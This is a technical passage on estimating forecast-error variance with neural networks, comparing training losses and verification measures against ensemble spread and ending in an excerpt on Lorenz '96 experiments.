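Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with a simple curve, $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A flat line through the wave leaves a mean squared error of 0.08, 800 times the noise variance. Once the network fits one stretch of the curve, points there can therefore have up to 800 times the weight of points it has not yet fitted. A network trained on the squared error fitted the whole curve in 100,000 updates, but one trained on the likelihood loss still had not fitted part of it after 10 million.

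They also predicted how a pushed object slides. Joint training with the likelihood loss gave a root-mean-square error of 0.019, compared with 0.007 for training with squared error. The network had assigned high variance to the cases with real physical interactions, which were the most important ones to get right. In weather forecasting, the equivalent might be rapidly deepening storms.

Sluijterman and colleagues add a second explanation, that the likelihood loss can have several local minima. In their example, 100 values scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model fits a separate variance to each group but a single mean to both. The loss has one minimum with the mean near 2 and a huge variance for the second group, and a much lower one with the mean near 5 and a huge variance for the first. A fit that starts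 near 2 stays at the higher minimum.

### Nix and Weigend's three phases

Nix and Weigend had already described the neglect of badly fitted cases in the 1990s. They avoided it by training in three phases:

- **Phase I.** Split the data at random into halves A and B. Train the mean on A with the squared error, and stop when the error on B is lowest.
- **Phase II.** Freeze the mean. Add a hidden layer for the variance, which receives both the inputs and the hidden units of the mean network, and train it on the squared errors from B. Use A to decide when to stop.
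- **Phase III.** Split the data again, unfreeze all the weights, and train everything on the likelihood loss.

The two-stage recipe corresponds to phases I and II. The table shows what each phase adds on Nix and Weigend's simulated data, with results on 100,000 new points. The squared error is divided by the overall variance of the target.

| Fit | Normalised squared error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
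| After phase I | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After phase II | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After phase III | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

Phase II accounted for three-quarters of the total reduction in the loss. Phase III reduced the squared error by 4%, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to the true mean. The forecast improved where the noise was low and became slightly worse where it was high. On the laser measurements, phase III reduced the squared error on new points by 11%.

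Sluijterman and colleagues later tested the benefit of fitting the mean first. On a yacht dataset, the root-mean-square error was 8.87 when they fitted both functions from the start, 1.00 when they fitted the mean first and then both together, and 1.12 when they fitted the mean, froze it and then fitted the variance. These figures are for equal regularisation (penalties on complicated functions, such as weight decay) of the mean and the variance. Across the seven datasets, they found no clear difference between freezing the mean after fitting it and continuing to train it.

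### Later remedies

Seitzer and colleagues introduced the $\beta$-weighted loss, which multiplies each case's likelihood loss by $v^\beta$. The slope for the predicted value is then divided by $v^{1-\beta}$ instead of $v$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the largest imbalance in the sine example falls from 800 to about 28, and with $\beta = 1$ it disappears. They compared several losses on 12 public datasets. For the accuracy of the forecast value, training on the squared error alone was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 datasets, the weighted loss on nine with $\beta = 1$ and seven with $\beta = 0.5$, and the plain likelihood loss on five. For the quality of the whole distribution, $\beta = 0.5$ did better than either extreme, so they recommend it as a starting point.

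With $\beta = 1$ the loss has the same slope with respect to the mean as squared error, yet the result is still worse on some datasets. This happens because the two outputs share the network's hidden layers, and training the variance output changes those layers. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) prevent this in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a method *faithful* if adding a variance output never makes the forecast value less accurate. Their loss adds the ordinary squared error to a likelihood loss that can change only the variance output, so the mean trains exactly as it would alone.

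The method of Stirn and colleagues matched the squared-error fit on all 11 public datasets, as its design guarantees. Ordinary joint training tied for the best forecast value on only one, and its error was 22 times larger on one dataset and 29 times larger on another. Stirn and colleagues note that fitting the mean first and then freezing it is also faithful. But they object that someone has to judge when the mean has converged, that stopping too early gives poor results, and that separate networks cannot share what they learn. Sharing saves a lot of computing for large image networks but very little for networks with 50 units per layer.

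| Method | Weight of an error when fitting the mean | Can the variance alter the mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood loss | $1/v$ | Yes |
| $\beta$-weighted loss, $\beta = 0.5$ | $1/\sqrt v$ | Yes |
| $\beta$-weighted loss, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | Only through shared layers |
| Faithful loss | 1 | No |
| Mean first, then frozen | 1 | No |

*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) uses methods from statistical physics to explain why joint training is so sensitive to regularisation. As the strength of the penalties changes, the solution switches abruptly from one kind of bad fit to another, with well-calibrated fits in between. The theory is not accurate enough to predict good settings, but it led to a way of searching for them that takes less computation. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) derives conditions that the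 best mean and standard deviation must satisfy for any network architecture, so changing the architecture probably won't remove the sensitivity.

Using separate networks for the mean and the variance does not make joint training stable either. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), a study of how radio signals weaken, compared shared, partly shared and independent networks under the likelihood loss. The average validation loss was 3.37 for the shared network and 3.46 for the independent ones, whose loss varied about ten times as much between runs. In Sacco and colleagues' recipe, it is the separate training that protects the mean.

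### Can modelling the variance improve the forecast?

Separate fitting estimates the mean less precisely, because cases with little noise contain more information about the mean and squared error gives them no extra weight. Suppose the error standard deviation is 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the rest, and a forecaster estimates a constant bias from 100 days. The estimate has a typical error of 0.22 °C with equal weights, 0.13 °C with weights of $1/v$ and 0.15 °C with weights of $1/\sqrt v$. These differences are negligible next to a forecast error of about 2.2 °C. But a network has thousands of parameters to estimate rather than a single bias, so the gain from weighting can be noticeable.

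*Halo* reports such a gain for electricity prices. It adds a second output, which estimates the scale of the error, to three existing forecasting networks and tests them in five markets. The price forecasts were more accurate in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6%, 3.7% and 16.5% for the three networks. Without the German market, the largest gain would be about 10%. Each score comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how much of the smaller gains is due to chance.

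The result seems to contradict Stirn and colleagues. *Halo* suggests that electricity prices have a volatility that changes over time, while there was nothing for the variance output to learn from the data in the earlier study. That can't fully explain the difference, because Stirn and colleagues also tested two sets of images with added noise of varying strength. Joint training with the likelihood loss still raised the error by about half on one set and more than doubled it on the other. The choice of loss probably matters more. *Halo* used the $\beta$-weighted loss with $\beta = 0.5$ for two of its networks and a loss based on the Laplace distribution for the third. The Laplace loss divides the absolute error by the predicted scale and so weights cases in a similar way. Stirn and colleagues also report gains of 2 to 3% from $\beta = 0.5$ on some measurements of gene activity.

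These results suggest that moderate weighting can improve the forecast by a few percent when the noise really varies, but that joint training on the plain likelihood from the start can make it many times worse. For weather forecasts it seems best to fit the mean first, then try a joint phase and keep its result only if it lowers the squared error on the validation set. Stormy cases are worth checking separately because they have the largest variances, so a joint phase gives them less weight. Nix and Weigend's phase III lost accuracy in a region of high variance. Sacco and colleagues did not test a joint phase.

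### Errors on memorised cases are too small

A variance network will be overconfident if it is trained on the mean network's errors on the mean network's own training cases. The mean network was fitted to reduce those errors, so they are smaller than the ones it will make on new forecasts.

For a linear correction, the size of the effect follows from a simple rule. If the correction has $p$ adjustable weights, $n$ independent training cases and a true noise standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error is about $\sigma\sqrt{1 - p/n}$ on the training cases and $\sigma/\sqrt{1 - p/n}$ on new ones. The predicted standard deviation is therefore too small by a factor of $1 - p/n$. With 1,000 cases and $\sigma$ = 2 hPa:

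| Adjustable weights | Error on training cases (hPa) | Error on new cases (hPa) | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 88% |
| 200 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 81% |
| 500 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 59% |

Large networks can fit their training cases exactly, and the likelihood loss then drives the predicted variance towards zero along with the errors. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found that the predicted variances shrank to nearly zero when no held-out data were used. Many joint methods performed well in their tests if training continued until the mean had converged and the variances were then rescaled on held-out data. They did not generally find that training neglected badly fitted cases, so memorisation may be the more serious problem for large networks.

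A network trained with Stirn and colleagues' faithful loss can still predict variances that are far too small. On a small housing dataset, their method gave the most accurate forecast values, but its average log likelihood on held-out cases was −17.4, compared with −0.97 for a constant standard deviation of 1. For the log likelihood to be that low, the squared errors must have averaged roughly 30 times the predicted variance or more.

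The solution is to train the variance network on errors from cases that the mean network was not trained on. Nix and Weigend did this by swapping the halves between phases I and II. In the example with 200 weights, a mean network trained on 500 cases has an error of 2.58 hPa on the other 500. The intervals then have the correct coverage, but they are 15% wider than if the mean network had used all the data.

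A ten-part split wastes less data. The program trains ten mean networks, each on nine-tenths of the cases, and computes each network's errors on the tenth it did not use. This gives 1,000 held-out errors for the variance network. A final mean network trained on all the cases then supplies the forecasts. Its error is 2.24 hPa and the held-out errors average 2.27, so the intervals are only about 1% too wide. Stirn and colleagues used the same kind of split to score their networks.

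Held-out cases must also be independent of the training cases. Nix and Weigend had only 1,000 laser measurements, which they interpolated to 31,200 training patterns and then split at random into halves. Both halves therefore contained points interpolated from the same measurements, which probably helps explain why the error bars were too narrow on new data despite the swap. Weather forecasts started on successive days are not independent either, so holding out whole years is safer than holding out random days.

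Sacco and colleagues describe a single training set of 7,000 cases and do not describe any exchange of data between the two networks. Each network has about 4,000 weights and is fitted to 56,000 target values, eight for each case. By the linear rule, the intervals would be about 7% too narrow, which is close to the 8% shortfall that remained at the shortest lead time when they trained on the true states. This may be a coincidence, because the rule is only rough for such a network. In their South Atlantic test, they found little improvement beyond 500 units per layer. A network of that size has about 450,000 weights and had only 5,096 training forecasts, so it depends heavily on early stopping and weight decay.

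Jordahn and colleagues fit the variance last, on held-out data, by attaching small linear outputs to the hidden layers of a network already trained on squared error. For eight properties of molecules, this gave a lower likelihood loss than any of the jointly trained networks. For a ninth, polarisability, the squared-error network had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.044 for ordinary joint training, and fitting a variance afterwards could not correct this. They use several hidden layers because the last one may have lost information needed to predict the variance. If one input determines the mean and another determines the noise, training only on the mean does nothing to preserve the second. Sacco and colleagues' variance network avoids this problem by starting from the original inputs.

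### Leaving the forecast uncorrected

A simpler option is to skip the mean network and train the variance network on the errors of the deterministic forecast, as Camporeale and colleagues did in their space-weather work. This avoids two problems with a mean network, which can neglect hard cases or memorise the errors that the variance network learns from. A physics-based model has not been fitted to each day in the archive, so its past errors are representative of its future ones. A machine-learned weather model has been trained on part of the archive, so only its errors from later years are safe to use. With either kind of model, the variance network can still memorise its own training cases, for example by assigning a large variance to each past forecast bust, so it needs early stopping.

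The disadvantage is that any bias stays in the forecast and inflates the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $b^2 + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the overall average error may not help. If a model's pressure forecasts are 1.5 hPa too low in half of all situations and 1.5 hPa too high in the other half, that average is zero. With a scatter of 2 hPa around each bias, the intervals are 25% wider than they would be after a perfect correction.

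The loss is also large at very long lead times, where a single run has twice the error variance of the seasonal average, so the intervals are 41% wider without a mean network to move the forecast towards that average.

A compromise is to subtract only the average past error for each place, season and lead time. This removes the constant part of the bias, but not the part that changes with the weather. If each average comes from 400 independent cases, the resulting overconfidence is about 0.25% by the linear rule, so there is no need to split the data.

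## How an estimated standard deviation is tested against ensemble spread

A variance network estimates a standard deviation for each new forecast. A single outcome can't show whether the estimate is right, so tests pool many forecasts and check two separate properties. The estimates are reliable if errors are as large as they imply, and they have discrimination if they are larger for forecasts that tend to have larger errors.

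Suppose that calm and stormy days are equally common and that forecast errors are Gaussian and unbiased, with a true standard deviation of 1 hPa on calm days and 2 hPa on stormy days. The table compares six estimates, all centred on the same forecast value. The constant estimate is √2.5 = 1.58 hPa, the root-mean-square error over all days. The network classifies the day correctly five times out of six and predicts 1.22 hPa for days it classes as calm and 1.87 hPa for days it classes as stormy, the root-mean-square errors of those two groups. Both ensembles are perfect, meaning that their members come from the same distribution as the outcome, so their only fault is their limited size.

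| Estimate | Coverage of 90% interval | Spread-error ratio | Correlation with absolute error | CRPS (hPa) | Gaussian likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 90% | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.846 | 1.69 |
| Constant | 90% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.871 | 1.92 |
| Half the true standard deviation | 59% | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.915 | 3.31 |
| Network | 90% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.860 | 1.83 |
| Spread of 50 members | 89% | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.848 | 1.72 |
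| Spread of 5 members | 82% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.874 | 2.42 |

Lower is better in the last two columns.

### Coverage and the histogram of outcomes

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. It can show that an estimate is too large or too small overall, as when the estimate is halved, but not whether it varies with the weather. The constant estimate has 90% coverage even though its interval is too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones. In a short test of 300 independent forecasts, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about 1.7 percentage points, and by more if the forecasts are for neighbouring days or places.

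Coverage checks one interval, while the *probability integral transform* (PIT) checks the whole distribution. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome $y$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and predicted standard deviation $\hat\sigma$,

$$u = \tfrac12\left[1+\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt2\,\hat\sigma}\right)\right].$$

An outcome equal to the forecast has $u = 0.5$, and an outcome one standard deviation higher has $u = 0.84$. If the predicted distributions are right, a histogram of $u$ is flat between 0 and 1. A standard deviation that is too small gives a U shape, one that is too large gives a dome, and a bias gives a slope. For an ensemble of $N$ members, forecasters usually count how often the outcome falls below all members, between the two lowest, and so on. This *rank histogram* has $N+1$ bins and requires no assumption about the shape of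 the distribution.

Sacco and colleagues summarise flatness with a $\chi^2$ score. For $M$ outcomes in $B$ bins, with $n_b$ outcomes in bin $b$, its standard form is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{B}{M}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(n_b - \frac{M}{B}\right)^2 .$$

A perfectly flat histogram scores zero, but a correct forecast scores $B-1$ on average because of chance (9 with ten bins). If the forecast has a real fault, the score grows roughly in proportion to $M$, so scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications* (Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the root-mean-square difference between the share of outcomes in each bin and $1/B$.

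A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is reliable. Haynes and colleagues cite a case in which some forecasts are too high, some are too low and some have too much spread, and the faults cancel to give a nearly flat histogram. A flat histogram does not prove discrimination either. The constant Gaussian in the example puts 23.5% of outcomes in the middle fifth of the histogram instead of 20%, only a slight dome. Replacing the Gaussian with the distribution of all past errors would make the histogram perfectly flat, although every day would still have the same error bar.

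### Comparing spread with error

The *spread-error ratio* compares the average predicted variance with the average squared error $e^2$:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{\hat\sigma^2}}{\overline{e^2}}} .$$

A value below 1 means that the error bars are too narrow on average. The variances have to be averaged before taking the square root, and Scher and Messori call doing the reverse a common pitfall. In the example, the true standard deviations average 1.5 hPa but the root-mean-square error is 1.58 hPa, so averaging the standard deviations would make a perfect estimate appear 5% too small.

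If an ensemble's own mean is the forecast, the ratio needs a correction for ensemble size. In a perfect ensemble, the outcome differs from the centre of the true distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of $N$ members also differs from that centre, with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The expected squared error is the sum of the two, so the corrected ratio is

$$R_N = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{N}\,\frac{\overline{s_e^2}}{\overline{e^2}}} .$$

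Without the correction, a perfect ensemble has a ratio of 0.91 with five members and 0.99 with 50. The correction factor applies when the ensemble variance $s_e^2$ is a sum of squares divided by $N-1$. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives the factor as $(N+1)/(N-1)$, which applies when the sum is divided by $N$. A network's standard deviation needs no correction factor, because it directly estimates the error of the forecast value that accompanies it.

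Bias lowers the ratio in the same way as a lack of spread. Other faults can cancel each other. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows this with simulations of 100,000 forecasts by a 50-member ensemble. In one simulation, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat, but the forecasts exaggerated every departure from normal, and each member had four times the true variance over time. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the simulation's settings imply that an ensemble mean 3 °C above normal is followed, on average, by an outcome only 1.6 °C above normal, although the spread is 0.84 °C. Rescaling the ensemble mean would cut its error to about 0.15 °C, and the spread would then be more than five times the error. Dirkson and Buehner recommend comparing the long-term mean and variance of the forecasts with those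 of the truth, and checking whether members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the truth.

A *binned spread-error plot* is a closer test of reliability than a single ratio. A forecaster groups the forecasts by predicted standard deviation and plots the root-mean-square error of each group against its average predicted standard deviation. If the estimate is reliable, the points lie on the diagonal. Haynes and colleagues summarise the plot by the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. In their test on vertical profiles of dewpoint, three of four networks followed the diagonal closely up to a standard deviation of about 8 °C and overestimated the error in the few cases above it, a fault that would hardly change an overall ratio.

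A constant standard deviation gives a single point on this plot, and that point can lie exactly on the diagonal. Therefore, only the range of standard deviations that the points cover shows discrimination.

### Why even a perfect estimate has a low correlation

The usual measure of discrimination is the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. This correlation does not depend on the overall size of the estimate, so halving every standard deviation in the example leaves it at 0.39. A constant estimate has no variation, so its correlation is undefined and is set to zero by convention.

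As in Nix and Weigend's simulated data, even the true standard deviation has a low correlation because individual errors are random. To calculate it, write the absolute error as $|\varepsilon| = \sigma|Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable independent of $\sigma$. The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ and the average of $Z^2$ is 1, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(\sigma,|\varepsilon|) = \sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\big(\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]-\mathrm{E}[\sigma]^2\big) = \sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma),$$

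$$\mathrm{Var}(|\varepsilon|) = \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]-\tfrac2\pi\,\mathrm{E}[\sigma]^2 .$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]-\frac2\pi\mathrm{E}[\sigma]^2}} .$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 or 2 hPa with equal probability, then $\mathrm{E}[\sigma] = 1.5$, $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2] = 2.5$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma) = 0.25$. The correlation between $\sigma$ and the absolute error is $0.798 \times \sqrt{0.25/1.068} \approx 0.39$. Errors on calm days ($\sigma = 1$) and stormy days ($\sigma = 2$) overlap a great deal, since the absolute error is below 1 hPa on 38% of stormy days and above 1 hPa on 32% of calm ones.

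The more $\sigma$ varies, the higher the correlation can be, up to a limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, credit this limit to a 1993 paper by Houtekamer. They report that the logarithm of the spread in real ensembles typically has a standard deviation over time of 0.3 to 0.5. If the spread is log-normal, as they assume, the formula gives a maximum of 0.36 to 0.53 for a perfect estimate. Published correlations generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Some of the higher values may come from pooling places or seasons whose errors always differ, which raises the correlation even if the estimate has no skill in telling one day from another. Correlating the variance with the squared error gives 0.34 rather than 0.39 in the example, with an upper limit of $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58.

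The correlation is therefore informative only when compared with its highest possible value. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, estimate this maximum by treating a randomly chosen ensemble member as the outcome. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts one to ten days ahead over the Brahmaputra basin, the actual correlations were 0.33 to 0.41, while the estimated maximum was 0.49 to 0.68. They also tested a statistical model whose standard deviation depended only on the forecast rainfall amount. Its correlation score was better than the ensemble's. When they grouped the forecasts by spread, the model was slightly better than the ensemble at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones. A standard deviation that requires no ensemble can therefore compete with ensemble spread, at least for rainfall, where errors tend to grow with the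 amount.

A high correlation between spread and error doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Scher and Messori generated ensembles with a neural-network weather model in several ways and chose the settings by different criteria. The settings with the highest correlation used perturbations ten times as strong as the settings with the smallest forecast error, and their error and CRPS were clearly worse. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that spread is likely to be most useful when it is unusually large or small, so a single correlation over all days may understate its value on those days.

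The *discard test* of Haynes and colleagues measures discrimination in units that are easier to interpret. It removes the forecasts with the largest predicted standard deviations and checks whether the error of the rest falls. On their simulated data, removing the most uncertain 30% brought the root-mean-square error of three networks below 1.0, their example of a user's limit. Like the correlation, the test is unaffected if every standard deviation is too small by the same factor.

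### Scores that combine reliability and discrimination

The CRPS and the Gaussian likelihood loss can be used to test estimated standard deviations as well as to train the network. Both penalise estimates that are the wrong size or vary too little. Meteorologists call the likelihood-based score the log score or *ignorance score*. They calculate it from the logarithm of the full probability density, so it differs from the likelihood loss only in its units and a constant.

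Discrimination has little effect on the CRPS. In the example, using the true standard deviation instead of a constant lowers the CRPS by only 3%. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect 50-member ensemble whose spread varied as much as that of the most variable real ensembles, and its CRPS was 6% better than that of a forecast with the same error distribution every day. A method whose forecast values are 3% more accurate could therefore have as good a CRPS as one with much better error bars. Comparing the total scores of two methods shows which complete forecast is better, but doesn't isolate the quality of the standard deviation.

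When networks perform similarly, their ranking can also depend on the score. Three of the networks that Haynes and colleagues trained on simulated data had almost equally accurate forecast values. One predicted a Gaussian distribution, one a skewed distribution and one a set of ensemble members. Of these three, the Gaussian network had the best log score (1.68) but the worst CRPS (0.748), while the ensemble-member network had the worst log score (1.78) but the best CRPS (0.717). A fourth network, which relied on randomly switching off parts of itself, had a spread-error ratio of only 0.36 and did worse than the other three on both scores.

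The log score of an ensemble also depends on how the forecaster turns a few members into a continuous distribution, and *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) notes that there are several methods. Fitting a Gaussian to five members works badly because the members sometimes nearly agree by chance, and the score then penalizes an ordinary error heavily. In the example, the five-member ensemble has a worse likelihood loss than a constant standard deviation, even though its members come from exactly the right distribution.

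### Sampling noise in the spread

For Gaussian members, the variance estimated from $N$ members has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$. Small relative changes in a standard deviation are half as large as those in the variance, so the relative error of the spread is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}},$$

or 35% for five members and 10% for 50. In the example, this noise lowers the correlation from 0.39 to 0.37 with 50 members and to 0.25 with five.

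Sampling noise also distorts the binned spread-error plot. If the true standard deviation is 1 hPa every day and the ensemble has five perfect members, the fifth of the forecasts with the smallest spread has an average spread of 0.50 hPa, and the fifth with the largest has an average of 1.46 hPa. The standard deviation of the actual error is 1 hPa in both groups. A forecaster could easily conclude that the ensemble responds too strongly to the weather, although the differences in spread come only from sampling noise. With 50 members, the two averages would be about 0.86 and 1.14 hPa.

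Small ensembles also give intervals that are too narrow, because the spread can be too small on many days even when it is right on average. In the example, the 90% interval from five members contains 82% of outcomes. Centring the interval on the mean of the same five members lowers coverage further, to 79%, because that mean has sampling error.

In the example, the network's standard deviation and the five-member ensemble's spread have almost the same correlation with the error, but for different reasons. The ensemble's spread is noisy, while the network sometimes misidentifies the kind of day. The network has correct coverage and better scores because its standard deviations already account for these misidentifications.

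### What a fair comparison requires

A network often corrects the forecast value as well as predicting its error, and the correction alone can improve coverage. Suppose a pressure forecast is 1.5 hPa too low on average and its error has a standard deviation of 2 hPa around that bias. If a method predicts a standard deviation of 2 hPa but leaves the bias in place, its 90% interval has 81% coverage. Removing the bias raises coverage to 90% with the same standard deviation. Better coverage than an uncorrected ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the network estimates variance well.

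To separate the two effects, a forecaster can center both standard deviations on the same forecast value, such as the network's corrected one, and rescale each to match the errors around that value. Any remaining difference in the scores comes from how the standard deviations vary. Testing the complete forecasts measures both effects together, which is still useful because users receive both the value and the error bar.

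Both methods also need a suitable reference for the truth. A network trained on one centre's analyses has an advantage over another centre's ensemble if the test also treats those analyses as the truth. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) addressed a similar problem by scoring each ensemble against the analyses that matched its starting states. They used ERA5 for their machine-learned ensemble and the operational analysis for ECMWF's. This avoids favouring one system, but it does not remove the errors that short forecasts share with their own analyses. When the reference is independent observations, Dirkson and Buehner subtract the observation error variance $\sigma_o^2$ from the mean squared error before comparing it with the spread. The equivalent adjustment for coverage is to add $\sigma_o^2$ to the predicted variance.

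The ensemble also has to be large enough for the conclusion to apply to ensembles in general. A network that beats five members has only beaten a noisy estimate of the spread, though that may be the relevant result for a centre that can run only five. Mahesh and colleagues compared 58 members with 50 and accepted the mismatch because they expected it to have little effect on the scores.

Finally, the ensemble should have the same access to past errors as the network. A raw ensemble has not had its spread adjusted to match past errors, while adjustment to past errors is exactly what training gives an error-trained network. A simple calibration replaces the ensemble variance with

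$$v = a + b\,s_e^2 ,$$

where the forecaster chooses $a$ and $b$ using the network's training period. In the example, the least-squares fit is $v = 1.63 + 0.35\,s_e^2$ for five members and $v = 0.33 + 0.87\,s_e^2$ for 50. With five members, most of the variance comes from the constant because most of the variation in the spread is noise. The calibration fixes the average size and reduces the noise, but it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot add discrimination.

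Calibration can also remove useful variation in an ensemble's spread. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) tested temperature forecasts for the western United States and river flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra. It found that post-processing could make an ensemble as reliable as a perfect one while losing the potential information in its changing spread. A comparison should therefore include the raw ensemble, the calibrated ensemble and a constant standard deviation for each place, season and lead time. If the network is only slightly better than the constant, most of its reliability comes from matching the average size of past errors.

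## Tests on a simulated chaotic system

In a small simulated system, the experimenter knows the true state at every step and can choose whether the forecast model is flawless or flawed. In real weather, forecasters never learn the true state, and they cannot remove a model's faults to find out how much of the error those faults cause. Sacco and colleagues therefore made their main comparison between networks and ensemble spread on the Lorenz '96 equations, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised in the mid-1990s to study the limits of prediction. Sacco, Zhen and colleagues (2020) had first trained a network with the likelihood loss on a small chaotic system in *Quantification of forecast uncertainty using neural networks*, once with random errors only and once with systematic errors as well.

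### The Lorenz '96 equations

The variables $x_1, x_2, \dots$ form a ring, like readings of one quantity at evenly spaced points around a circle of latitude. Each of them changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_{i-1}\,(x_{i+1}-x_{i-2}) - x_i + F .$$

The product term represents transport by the wind. It moves energy (half the sum of the squares of the variables) from one variable to another but leaves the total unchanged, because its contributions cancel around the ring. The term $-x_i$ acts as friction, and the constant $F$ supplies energy, as sunlight does for the atmosphere. If every variable equals $F$, the terms balance and nothing changes. But with $F = 8$, even a tiny departure from that balance grows, and irregular waves travel around the ring and never settle into a repeating pattern.

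The rate at which nearby states separate gives the system a rough time scale. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, equate one time unit with about five days in the atmosphere. On that scale, one of Sacco and colleagues' time steps (0.0125 units) represents about an hour and a half, and their lead times of 4, 80 and 160 steps represent about six hours, five days and ten days.

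### Switching model error on

The *perfect-model* experiment uses the equation above, with eight variables and $F = 8$, as both the real weather and the forecast model. The accumulated model error $\delta_l$ is therefore zero, and all forecast errors come from errors in the starting state.

For the *imperfect-model* experiment, the simulated weather has a second layer. Each of the eight slow variables now has 32 small, fast ones attached to it, which play the part of thunderclouds and other processes too small for a forecast model's grid:

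$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_{i-1}(x_{i+1}-x_{i-2}) - x_i + F - \frac{hc}{b}\sum_{j=32(i-1)+1}^{32i} y_j ,$$

$$\frac{dy_j}{dt} = cb\,y_{j+1}(y_{j-1}-y_{j+2}) - c\,y_j + \frac{hc}{b}\,x_{i(j)} .$$

Here $x_{i(j)}$ is the slow variable to which $y_j$ belongs, $h$ is the coupling strength, $b$ is the ratio between the two layers' spatial scales, and $c$ is the ratio between their time scales. The usual values are $h = 1$ and $b = c = 10$.

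The forecast model has no fast variables. A straight line in $x_i$ replaces their average effect, as a simplified formula does for clouds in a weather model. Sacco and colleagues took the line from Scheffler, Ruiz and Pulido (2018), in *Inference of stochastic parameterizations for model error treatment*, who had fitted it to a run of the full system with $F = 20$. In that fit, the constant forcing and the fast variables together contribute $19.169 - 0.813\,x_i$. The energy supply is therefore close to 20 when $x_i$ is near zero, and falls to about 11 when $x_i = 10$. (Sacco and colleagues print 19.16 as the slope and −0.81 as the constant. With that slope the variables would grow without limit, so the two numbers have almost certainly changed places.)

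For any given $x_i$, the actual effect of the fast variables varies around the line. The forecast model misses this variation and any curvature in the average effect. Errors grew faster in the imperfect-model experiment, but Sacco and colleagues had also raised $F$ from 8 to 20, and the stronger forcing may account for part of the difference.

### The design and the five methods

Sacco and colleagues ran the simulated weather for 500 time units. Every four steps they observed all eight slow variables, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A data assimilation system with 50 ensemble members combined these observations with short forecasts to produce the analyses. They used 7,000 cases for training, 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. But with one analysis every four steps, a run of 500 units yields only 10,000 analyses, so one of the printed figures must be wrong. With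 one time unit representing five days, the 7,000 training cases cover a little under five years of six-hourly forecasts.

They compared five methods:

| Method | Forecast value | Error standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | Run from the mean analysis | Constant, from its past differences from the analyses |
| Ensemble | Mean of 50 members | Spread of the members |
| Spread-trained network | Single run, corrected by the mean network | Learned from the ensemble's variance |
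| Error-trained network, squared-error variance loss | Same corrected value | Learned from past errors |
| Error-trained network, Gaussian likelihood loss | Same corrected value | Learned from past errors |

The three networks have the same root-mean-square error because they share one mean network, so any difference between them comes from the variance. All scores use the true state as the reference, although the training used only analyses, as it would have to in practice. Sacco and colleagues scored only forecasts more than 20 steps apart, to make them closer to independent, and randomly resampled these 500 times to obtain confidence intervals. They also calculated the CRPS but left it out because it added nothing to the other measures.

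Most of the scores are available only as bar charts, so the table gives the order of the methods.

| Measure | Lead time (steps) | Perfect model | Imperfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 4 | All similar | Networks lowest |
| | 80 | Ensemble mean slightly lowest | Networks lowest |
| | 160 | Ensemble mean lowest, then networks, then single run | Networks lowest |
| Coverage of 90% interval | 4 | Much too low for error-trained networks | Error-trained networks worse than spread-trained |
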